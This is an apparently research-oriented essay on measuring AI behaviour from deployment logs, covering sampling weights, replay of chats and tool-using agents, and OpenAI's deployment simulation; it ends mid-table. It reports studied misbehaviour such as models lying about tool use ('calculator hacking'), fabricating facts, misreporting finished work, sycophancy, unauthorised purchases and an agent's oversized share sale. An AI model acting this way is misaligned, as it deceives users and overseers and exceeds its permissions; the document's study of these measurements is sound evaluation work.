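The simple average treats coding as half of what the system does. To match real traffic, the researcher multiplies each context's average by its share of the traffic and adds the results, which for all four observers gives 0.95 × 7.0 + 0.05 × 5.5 = 6.925. Without the weights, the system would look about 0.7 points less candid than it is across its actual traffic. Because B is harsh only about coding, which is rare, B would look a full point harsher than A without the weights but is only 0.1 points harsher over typical traffic.

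Calculating the gap between the support and coding averages requires no weights, because each average comes from a single context. Equal samples also make the estimate of that gap more precise. With 190 support prompts and 10 coding prompts, the sampling error would be about 2.3 times as large as with 100 of each.

Oversampling a rare type of prompt makes the overall average less precise. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, track this with an "effective sample size", the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, each support prompt has a weight of 1.9 (95% of the traffic over 50% of the sample) and each coding prompt a weight of 0.1. The 200 prompts therefore estimate the overall average about as precisely as 110 equally weighted prompts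 would.

Dobi and colleagues work at Pinterest, where they estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a rule. An automated risk score makes suspicious posts more likely to enter the daily sample. If *p* is a post's probability of selection on each draw, the estimate is

share of views = sum of (views × violation ÷ *p*) ÷ sum of (views ÷ *p*)

where "violation" is 1 or 0. Dividing by *p* undoes the oversampling, so the risk score affects which posts get checked but not the expected result. A small constant in the selection formula keeps every post's probability above zero, since no weight can bring back a post that had no chance of selection. The commerce study accepted unconverted conversations only if they had at least eight user messages, so no weighting of its sample could describe the shorter ones.

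Weights also magnify mistakes about ordinary items. If an observer wrongly flags one low-risk response that represents thousands like it, the estimated rate jumps. Dobi and colleagues recheck the flagged posts that most affect the estimate before they accept a sudden rise as real. Even without weights, if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, an observer who wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will report roughly double the true rate. Two observers who agree on every real violation can therefore report very different rates.

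Some samples have no usable weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on deliberately difficult conversations from real use, and on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Converting them into rates for ordinary traffic would require knowing how likely a user is to notice and flag an error, which probably varies a lot between users. Such a set can still show whether observers agree about hard cases.

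In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues do not expect the company's uniform samples to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. They suggest that future versions oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

### What never enters the sample

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats and traffic from OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build products on the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, because their software could not process them. They acknowledge that their estimates best represent the conversations that remained.

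The manager with the support chats and coding sessions could not use this sample. If the support product runs through the API and the coding sessions run in Codex, the sample contains neither, and weighting can't add them. ChatGPT conversations about refunds and code would be a poor replacement because they lack the operator's instructions, and because people who ask a chatbot about code may want different things from engineers who work with an agent all day.

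Exclusions within a context are easier to overlook. A sample of ChatGPT traffic that leaves out attachments shows little about how the system handles long documents. People may opt out of data sharing or open a temporary chat because the subject is private, so the sample may contain too few sensitive conversations.

It is hard to measure how much data is lost when users must consent to sharing their chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 people, who made about 90 queries each and could delete any exchange they wanted to keep out of the study. Only six people deleted anything, for a total of 14 queries, but all of them knew from the start that researchers were collecting their chats and could have taken private matters elsewhere.

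For agents, a log also has to contain enough to rebuild the workspace. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, choosing tasks with at least one tool call and a recoverable conversation and workspace. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about internal use more than about customers' use. The sample may leave out some internal use too, since tasks that depend heavily on live outside systems are probably the hardest to recover, and an agent may be able to do the most damage in those tasks.

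### Public logs as a substitute

Researchers outside the AI companies usually have no private logs to sample. The best-tested alternative is WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three newer models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and had the model write a new final response to each conversation. They compared the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic after release. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private logs. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of 2.44× means an estimate of about 24 or about 4 in 100,000. They also used WildChat to predict which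 of two models would do better in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The result is respectable for such old and limited data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, than for other categories.

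A more basic limitation of WildChat for comparing contexts is that it comes from one free chat service, so it has no separate support product or company coding agent to compare. It is more useful for comparing observers, because reviewers at rival companies, who can't share their customers' chats with each other, can all rate responses to the same public prompts.

Sheahan and Carroll did something similar with automated judges. They collected responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models at four companies and had an OpenAI model judge them. When they replaced the judge with another OpenAI model, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But this comparison would not reveal a bias towards OpenAI's models if both judges shared it. Agreement on casual chat is also weak evidence of agreement elsewhere, since observer B matches A on support but differs by two points on coding.

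### How old the logs are

Private logs go out of date too. OpenAI lists new tools, product changes, world events and seasonal shifts among the reasons past traffic may not match future traffic. Williams and colleagues add changes in privacy rules, which can affect what conversations a researcher may use.

Their logs covered periods from two weeks (for GPT-5.4) to about three months (for GPT-5), and misbehaviour rates varied within those periods. For the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Among the categories that varied most, the change of model mattered more. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of what users asked, because OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments.

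Williams and colleagues sampled logs from long time windows, which cover more kinds of use and smooth out seasonal swings. They now think the most recent logs might have given better forecasts.

When comparing observers, the researcher should instead prioritize sampling every context from the same weeks. If the support chats come from March and the coding sessions from May, the difference between them includes two months of changes to the product and its users. If coding sessions are scarce, the researcher can lengthen the window for both contexts and draw the same number from each week.

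### What the model had besides the conversation

Re-rating uses the response the system originally gave, so it doesn't require recreating the conditions that produced it. Regeneration does, and a saved conversation often contains only part of what the model received.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical benchmark questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the ordinary chat pages and through the API, within seconds of each other. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. They also tried adding publicly circulated system prompts for these products and varying the sampling and reasoning settings, but none of these changes reliably closed the gap. Some of the gap may come from differences between model versions, since the companies don't generally disclose exactly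 which version answers in the chat product.

**System prompt.** A replay should use the system prompt that was live on the day of the log. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) compares outputs under different system prompts and attributes 24.4% of the variance in their similarity, on average, to the choice of prompt. The figure was 43% on school maths problems, where prompts lead to different styles of working, and under 2% on a broad knowledge test whose questions mostly have one standard answer. Leaving out the prompt can also make a model look worse than it does to users. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of failures that models pick up from patterns in their training data, reports much lower failure rates in Claude models when the input includes Anthropic's published system prompts.

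**Memory.** Many chat products store facts about the user and add them to later conversations. Jain and colleagues tested how this affects sycophancy by giving models accounts of personal conflicts and checking whether the advice included any criticism of the user. Adding a memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. A replay without memory would make the first three look less sycophantic than they are in use.

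A model can be influenced by information it doesn't need, so this is compatible with the companion data, in which 96.6% of sampled messages needed nothing from outside the thread. Behnam and colleagues also found that the wording used to restore the history matters. When the same text was labelled "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models brought up the past more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points, even when nothing called for it.

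If a user wrote "summarise the attached contract" and the log doesn't include the contract, the model can only ask for it or make something up during replay. Observers would then rate how the model handles a missing file, when the user's complaint may have been about a bad summary.

**Tool definitions.** An agent receives a description of each tool it may use, including its name and accepted inputs. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) replayed public agent sessions to study whether models can recognise tests. Many sessions did not identify the agent software that produced them, so the researchers had to infer it. They left the old tool calls in the conversation but gave the model no tools for its new response.

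A model replayed without its tools can describe running the tests but can't run them, and some models hide this. OpenAI gives models a task that needs web search when the search tool is unavailable, and counts how often the final answer leaves this out. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A replay without tools could therefore cause dishonesty that would not have occurred in deployment, and much more of it in one model than in another.

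The replay should give the model the original date. Suppose a customer wrote on March 20 to ask whether they could still return a purchase from March 1 under a 30-day policy. The right answer was yes, but a model working from a June date will answer no.

**Private details.** Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying information before they used any conversation. If this removes the user's home state, a model may ask where the user lives before it answers a tax question, and so look more careful than the logged model, which had that information. Behnam and colleagues replaced identifiers with consistent substitutes, so that a person has the same false name throughout. This keeps the conversation readable, but a substitute can change the right answer, for example if the false home state has a different tax rate. They also shifted the timestamps. If every date moves by the same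 amount, intervals such as the customer's 19 days stay the same, but a question about the coming public holiday may no longer make sense.

### When missing context hides a real difference

Observers can agree completely about a replay that has lost the difference they were supposed to examine. That difference might be whether the agent had a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells it when to get the user's approval before acting. In OpenAI's tests of agents in realistic workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 8.0% of tests with the policy and 18.8% without it.

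Imagine two products that use GPT-5.6 Sol for similar work, only one of which includes the policy. Suppose their rates in real use match OpenAI's tests. A researcher replays tasks from both, but the logs don't contain the system prompts:

| | Product with the policy | Product without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in real use | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| Rate in a replay without system prompts | 18.8% | 18.8% |

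Every observer of the replay would correctly rate the two products' replayed sessions as equally risky. The original observers had also described their own products correctly, but the replay left out the instructions that made the products behave differently. The manager might therefore wrongly conclude that the original observers had disagreed because one was stricter. Adding observers would not help, because they would all read sessions with the same instructions missing.

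The size of this error depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3.0% with the policy and 3.4% without, so leaving the policy out would hardly matter for that model. An omission can also create a false difference between contexts if it affects one more than the other. Coding sessions often depend on files and tools, while many support chats are nearly complete as text, so a replay that drops files and tools will mostly damage the coding responses.

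Re-rating some of the logged responses alongside the regenerated ones is a partial check for missing context. If observers see a gap between contexts in the logged responses that disappears when the same model regenerates them, missing context is a likely cause. The observers may also need some of that context. If a companion AI mentions the user's sister, and the user last mentioned her two thousand messages ago, observers who see only the current conversation may all agree that the AI made her up.

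## Regenerating chat responses and checking them against production

A company can measure how far regenerated responses differ from deployed ones by replaying its logs through a new model before release, then comparing the results with what the model does in production, meaning real use by customers. Williams and colleagues did this for several OpenAI models with a procedure they call deployment simulation, which they built to forecast misbehaviour. A single automated judge labelled every response, so the procedure doesn't compare observers. But it provides realistic items from a model nobody has used yet and a test of whether those items resemble production responses, both of which a comparison of observers needs.

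### The five steps

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model (the one the company may release) write the next response, under conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
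4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each, and count. If the judge flags 20 responses in 100,000 as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same judge with the same instructions on the new model's production traffic, and compare.

To add observers at step 4, a researcher would give the same regenerated responses to several people or several judges instead of one judge, and analyse the ratings as a crossed design.

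A comparison of observers has different judges rate the same responses. Deployment simulation instead uses one judge to rate both replayed and production responses, so an accurate forecast is no evidence that the judge is right. A judge that misses half of all harassment will miss about half of it in both sets, and the forecast will still look accurate.

For the misalignment categories, the judge also read the model's private reasoning, which many observers don't see. One of these categories, "fabricated facts", covers cases where the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't, so a reviewer who sees only the answer can't apply the definition. Before comparing an internal monitor with an outside auditor, a researcher would have to show the reasoning to both or to neither.

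### How good the forecasts were

The study's 1.3 million conversations come from deployments of four "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 are from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are types of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results.

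Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses "challenging prompts", which are production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these before each release, though only for nine of the content categories. The other forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did.

A company deciding whether to release a model probably cares most about whether a problem will get better or worse. In 13 cases, a content category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where neither model produced any violations on the test, so the test predicted no change. For smaller changes, the simulation had no advantage.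 It was correct in 8 of 14 cases, and the challenging prompts were correct in 9.

Most of these are also retrospective. The researchers ran the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 replays after those models had been in use, so only for the four large changes at GPT-5.4 did they fix their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. Forecasts from the simulation were right for all four of those changes, and forecasts from the challenging prompts were right for two.

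The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 predictions (20 categories for each of three models). A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 responses, and any forecast that puts the common categories high and the rare ones low will correlate well. For the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

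The typical size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5×, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

### The preregistered tests

Preregistration means depositing predictions and planned tests before seeing the results, so that researchers can't choose whichever analysis flatters them. Williams and colleagues registered the hypotheses that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates and that it would beat the challenging prompts. For each category, they scored a forecast rate *p* against the *K* flagged responses among *N* production responses:

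score = −[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

A lower score is better, and a forecast scores badly if it made the actual count look very unlikely.

They then averaged the difference in scores across categories and tested how easily chance could produce it. If neither method is better, each category's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test goes through all 512 possible combinations of signs for the nine categories and counts how many give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one.

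The forecasts went through three versions, and Williams and colleagues report the results for all of them. The fractions show in how many categories the simulation scored better:

| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before GPT-5.4's release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, after changes to the replay software | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
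| Final, after two corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The team made the April forecasts after the release but a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted the forecasts to the results.

The researchers then found two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. A programming error had weakened the challenging-prompts forecast, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates seem less predictive than they were. Because the team corrected the errors after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, even though it is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and they passed neither test.

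The results therefore don't support the claim that the simulation beats assuming no change. A few categories decided this outcome. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, where it forecast 198.2 per 100,000 against an actual rate of 206.8 and a previous rate of 65.0. That gain was smaller than its combined losses on fabricated facts (forecast 127.2, actual 322.3, previous 267.7) and calculator hacking, which the next part of this section explains.

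Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, where a forecast of no change is hard to improve on. The simulation came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the other 9. I would discount that split somewhat, because a forecast of no change is necessarily off by at least 1.5× in the first group and by less in the second, and nobody knows before release which categories belong to which group.

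### Where the errors came from

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. It is the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. In a retrospective test, the automated audit of step 3 would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

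Either the replay's software and tools differed from production, or users' conversations had changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues added a same-model replay, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated responses from its own logs:

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own logs, against GPT-5.4 in production | The replay environment | Environment error |
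| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's logs, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The source of the prefixes | Prefix error |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's logs, against GPT-5.4 in production | Both | Full forecast error |

The errors multiply:

forecast ÷ production = (forecast ÷ same-model replay) × (same-model replay ÷ production)

They can also cancel each other out. Suppose some behaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 in production, 10 times in the same-model replay and 18 times in the forecast. The forecast is only 10% too low, but the environment halved the rate and the older conversations happened to raise it by 80%. Anyone who checked only the forecast would conclude that the replay was realistic.

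Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. For calculator hacking, this implies that the replay environment alone cut the rate by a factor of at least eight (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that their environment errors came mainly from a difference between their sampling software and production's, which they have since fixed. Tools that depend on the outside world are a harder problem, and calculator hacking needs a tool.

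The prefix comparison still mixes two changes. GPT-5.2's logs come from December and January and GPT-5.4's from March, so users may have been asking for different things. The earlier assistant turns also come from different models, so with GPT-5.2's logs, GPT-5.4 has to continue from an off-policy prefix, one containing replies it did not write. A researcher could separate the two changes by repeating the comparison on opening messages only, which have no earlier replies.

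### Same-model replay as a control for observers

A reviewer might have reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 pretends to search the web when it is doing sums. If a manager had a panel check this by reading 100,000 responses from the replay, the panel would find about two cases, where production would have had about 35. The panel's members would agree almost perfectly, and the reviewer would seem to have exaggerated. Both would be right, because the reviewer was describing the product and the panel was rating the replay.

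As with the missing system prompts, more observers would not help. The manager needs a same-model replay, in which the model that wrote the logged responses generates new ones from the same prefixes. Someone then mixes the logged and new responses and removes the labels, and every observer rates both sets.

Here is how that might look for the made-up support and coding products, using the four observers' averages for the regenerated responses from before and adding ratings of the logged ones:

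| | Support chats | Coding sessions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged responses | 7.1 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Regenerated by the same model | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Replay barely changed the scores for the support chats but lowered those for the coding sessions by 0.8 points, perhaps because some of the files were missing from the replay. Replay accounts for nearly half of the 1.5-point gap between the products.

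The same check applies to each observer separately. B rated the regenerated coding sessions about two points lower than the other observers did. If B also rates the logged sessions two points lower, the disagreement is about the product. If the gap on the logged sessions is only half a point, B was mostly reacting to something the replay introduced, such as an agent guessing at the contents of a missing file.

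A distortion that affects both contexts equally doesn't change the gap between them, because it cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses similar reasoning. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared simulations of the two models and did not use GPT-5.5's production rates. It predicted, for example, about 30% fewer cases of the model misrepresenting whether it had finished its work.

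The distortion is sometimes roughly equal for both models. In production, harassment occurred at 56.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 63.4 for GPT-5.4. The earlier study's simulations gave 37.6 and 36.5, too low by a similar factor both times. For sexual content, the simulation was about right for GPT-5.1 (56.2 against 53.0 in production) but much too low for GPT-5.2 (37.8 against 88.7). It therefore predicted a fall between the two models, but the production rate rose by two thirds. This was the only one of the 13 large changes that the simulation got wrong.

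### How much data the control needs

OpenAI ran the same-model control on GPT-5.5. The median error for the harmful-content categories was 1.2×, and the errors were mostly consistent with noise. The median error for the misalignment categories was 1.5×, and noise is unlikely to explain the errors in several of them.

The test behind those judgments is simple. Let *a* be the number of flagged responses in production and *b* the number in the replay, from samples of the same size, and let *k* = 1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*). If the true rates are equal, then about 90% of the time the two measured rates will differ by a factor of less than

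exp(1.645 ÷ √*k*)

With around 10 flagged responses in each sample, that factor is 2.1, so a replay that halved the rate of the behaviour could easily pass. With 100 in each, it is 1.26. If the behaviour occurs 5 times per 100,000 responses, finding 100 cases in each sample takes two million responses from production and another two million from the replay. Few organisations outside the largest AI companies could do that. Rating candour out of 10 takes far fewer responses, because every response adds information about the average.

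The control also goes out of date. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation software too much. A control run on the old model may also not be valid for the new one. If the new model uses the browser more, a faulty browser tool that hardly affected the old model could affect it a lot. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, which is good news to the extent that the same replay could reproduce it in a model known to do it.

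### One response at a time

Deployment simulation replaces only one response. The user's later messages were replies to the logged response, so a researcher can't simply reuse them after the new one. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, the logged response is "What is your order number?", and the customer writes "4417". If the new response only explains the refund policy, "4417" makes no sense as the next message.

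The sampled message can come from anywhere in a conversation, so the replay includes responses deep into long chats. But a different model wrote all the assistant's earlier replies, which makes it hard to see habits that build up through a model's own replies. One complaint mentioned earlier was that a model had spent two weeks telling someone they were a "chosen one". If a new model took over on the last day, we could see whether it played along, but not whether it would have brought the conversation to that point itself.

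Emotional reliance, where a model encourages a user to depend on it, seems like the sort of behaviour this problem would affect. Its forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 32.1. The gap fits the explanation, but environment error could also have caused much of it.

Simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement, which is somewhat reassuring, but this finding comes from preliminary experiments. The judge in the main study labelled only the final response, so the method does not measure how a conversation developed over an hour, even if that is what an observer is complaining about.

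Replay also removes the user's reaction. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to look for unknown kinds of misbehaviour by examining how users respond. A regenerated response has no such evidence because no user read it. When observers rate logged and regenerated responses together, the researcher should therefore end each logged conversation at the response being rated. Otherwise a customer's "that's not what I asked" will lower the ratings of the logged responses only and reveal which ones they are.

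Another language model can keep the conversation going by playing the user. OpenAI does this in its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where the simulated users are realistic but deliberately difficult. On fixed self-harm conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's responses complied with policy 94.5% of the time and GPT-5.5's 91.7%. In the conversations with simulated users, the figures were 85.6% and 86.8%, so the ranking reversed. The two tests use different material and the gaps are small, so the reversal may mean little.

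To compare observers, the researcher would record each simulated conversation once and show everyone the same recording. The simulated user is one more thing that can differ from production. If it is more patient than the real customers, every observer will see the support product as better than it is.

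## Replaying agents that use tools and change their surroundings

When a replayed agent takes an action the logged agent never took, the log contains no result for it, and the agent can't continue without one. Many tools are also stateful, which means they depend on or change something outside the conversation, such as a folder of files or a database.

In a hypothetical coding session in March, a programmer asks an agent to fix a shop's returns page, which rejects customers a day too early. The agent opens the file that calculates the deadline, changes one line, runs that file's 14 tests and reports that they pass. In June, a researcher re-executes the task with a newer model. The new model changes the same line but then runs all 600 tests in the project, some of which start by emptying a table in a test database that the whole company shares.

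Nobody ran all 600 tests in March, so the researcher has to get a result from somewhere. Observers will judge the agent's candour by comparing its final report with what the tests showed, so a wrong result could change every rating. There are four main ways to supply one:

| Source of the result | What the agent gets back | Where it breaks | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live tools | Real results from today's systems | The code and the database have changed since March | The tests empty a table that colleagues are using |
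| Stored results | The logged result of a matching call | The log has no matching call | None, because nothing runs |
| Rebuilt container | Real results from a copy of the March files | The copy lacks the shared database and perhaps some files | Only to the copy, if it has no connection to real systems |
| Tool simulator | A language model's prediction of the result | A believable result can be wrong | None from text alone, but some if the simulator can reach real systems |

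(A container is an isolated computing environment with its own files and installed programs.)

### Live reruns and controlled replays

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes live reruns from controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again, so a difference from the logged session can come from the agent or from the tools. In a controlled replay, the researcher freezes the environment or sets rules for what the tools return.

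With live tools, the June replay would start from June's code. If a colleague had fixed the returns page in April, the new model would correctly report that it can't find the bug, and observers who know only the programmer's request might think it was making excuses.

Live tools can also do damage. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems would defeat the purpose of testing it first, since it could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the test. Limiting the agent to reading removes most of the danger, but a web search can still send a customer's name outside the company. Live calls are fine for tools like a calculator, which change nothing and always give the same answer to the same input.

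A controlled replay needs a rule for tool calls that match nothing in the log. Khatchadourian notes that a list of canned responses is not enough if the agent makes different calls, and agents often do. On 50 synthetic data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time but used the same sequence of tools only 26% of the time.

One of those cases was a trade record with a negative price. All three runs quarantined the record, but only one called the tool for escalating the problem to a human. Observers who read different runs could disagree about whether the agent asked for help, so they all need the same recording, as they do with simulated users.

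Before the next run, the researcher also has to undo whatever the agent changed. If a second run starts in the folder the first run left behind, the agent will find the returns page already fixed. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) requires every task to specify its starting snapshot, its reset procedure and the kind of replay it supports.

### Serving results from the log

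Stored results cost almost nothing, but replay systems differ in what they treat as a match.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) matches calls by name and order, so the third call to a tool gets the third recorded result. The replay stops with an error if it makes more or fewer calls to that tool than the log contains, but a different request in the same position still gets the recorded result. For example, if every command goes through one tool called "terminal" and the new model runs all 600 tests where the old one ran 14, it would get back "14 passed". This is less of a problem for Chronicle's intended use, testing changes to an agent's code, because there the model's own calls can come from the log too.

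*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a stricter match on the content of the request, with two modes for handling requests that don't match. Permissive mode makes a fresh call, which in June would mean actually running the 600 tests. Strict mode stops at the first event that differs from the log. This is safe, but it loses the sessions in which the new model behaved differently. If the new model is more careful and runs the full tests more often, a strict replay will discard much of the evidence that it is more careful.

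Even an exact match can return the wrong result. Suppose the new model makes a faulty edit, then runs the same 14 tests with the same command as in March. The replay returns the logged result, "14 passed", which came from the old model's correct edit. The new model reports success, every observer rates the report as candid, and nobody notices that the returns page is still broken. Chawla and Koul warn that a stored result is faithful only if it depends on nothing except the recorded input. They name clocks and databases as exceptions, and files that the agent has edited are another.

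Their experiments also show that a replay can reveal little if no tools run. They used six small recorded incidents, such as one in which an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when asked for about $1,000. They added safety checks to the tools, then made 192 small alterations to the corrected code. A test that took every result from the log caught none of the alterations, because the altered code never ran. When the tool ran live and only the earlier steps came from the log, the tests caught 51, and none of the alterations they missed let the unsafe action through. Chawla and Koul advise pointing any destructive live tool at an isolated copy.

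*AgentRewind* (2026) deals with edited files by saving the workspace before and after every call. To resume from a chosen point, the system returns logged results for the earlier calls and restores the files from that point, without rerunning the old commands. The new model could then take over with the right files. An ordinary deployment log is unlikely to include a copy of the files at every step, though, so the researcher usually has to reconstruct them.

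### Rebuilding the starting environment

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, reconstruct the files and software behind real coding sessions. They collected about 20,000 sessions from June and July 2026, identified 14,603 that involved code, and selected 300 with a similar mix of tasks and users. They kept 129 of these as the final tasks. The recovery has four steps:

1. Language-model agents copy out every piece of a file that appears in the log and reverse the changes made during the session. They download public data where they can, and fill the remaining gaps with invented content that fits the visible code.
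2. Another agent works out what software was installed at the start. If the session used a package before installing it, the package belongs in the starting environment. If the session installed it halfway through, the package has to stay out until then.
3. The system runs the logged tool calls again in their original order, and a judge model compares each new result with the logged one.
4. The agents repair whatever caused the mismatches and repeat the replay, usually for up to three rounds. A person then checks the result.

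The judge gives each call a score *m* between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two results are identical. The replay score is the average over the *n* calls that the judge scored:

replay score = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Human reviewers accepted 38 of the 46 rebuilt workspaces they could assess (82.6%). The mean replay score was 0.9175 over 132 of 143 trial cases. Ten of the other eleven needed unsupported hardware or platforms, and the assessment of the eleventh was incomplete. Both results come from sets of sessions used to calibrate the method, so they don't directly describe the 129 final tasks.

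Repair raised the mean replay score from 0.82 to 0.92. In a comparison on 29 cases, the hardest group rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after the full procedure, but the easiest fell from 0.99 to 0.93. Shi and colleagues grouped the cases by their earlier scores, and unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so chance may explain part of both changes. Still, keeping the earlier version of an environment seems sensible whenever a repair lowers its score.

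### Old calls and new calls

A high replay score shows that the copy returns the old results for the old calls, but the June replay needs the result of a call that nobody made in March.

The March session opened one file and ran its 14 tests. Recovery agents could restore everything those steps touched and earn a perfect score of 1. The other 586 tests depend on files that never appeared in the log. The agents would have invented these files or, if they seemed irrelevant, left them as empty placeholders. When the new model runs the full set, it may see dozens of failures that have nothing to do with the returns page. It might then spend the rest of the session on them, or honestly report that the project is badly broken, and observers would be rating its response to a faulty reconstruction of the project.

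The average can also hide a mismatch in an important call. If a session has 20 calls and 19 match fully but a test run scores 0, the replay score is still 0.95. That test run is probably the most important call in the session for judging candour.

Some errors can't lower the score. If the recording software drops error messages from every tool result, and the researcher uses it for both the original session and the replay, the two records will still match. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a follow-up to Khatchadourian's study, shows that a check for agreement does not detect systematic omissions like this.

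A tougher test would hide some logged calls from the recovery agents, then check whether the rebuilt environment returns the right results for those calls. This would still cover only calls the old agent made. If a project's real files survive, the researcher could also rebuild them from the log alone and run new commands in both the real project and the copy.

A company that replays its own agents can often restore the code without guessing, because it has the code's full history. But even a perfect copy of the March code doesn't include the shared database. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their rebuilt tasks lack essential files even after a person has checked them.

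### Simulating the tools

A tool simulator is a language model that produces the result a tool call would probably have returned. Williams and colleagues tested one on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They sampled only from traffic for which they had the full state of the code, and gave the simulator four aids:

| Aid | What it adds | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
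| The original trajectory (the logged messages, calls and results) | An identical call can get the logged result, and a similar call something close to it | The new model may take a very different path |
| The code from the time of the session, in a container | The simulator can run a command and return the actual result | Some commands need the network or an outside system |
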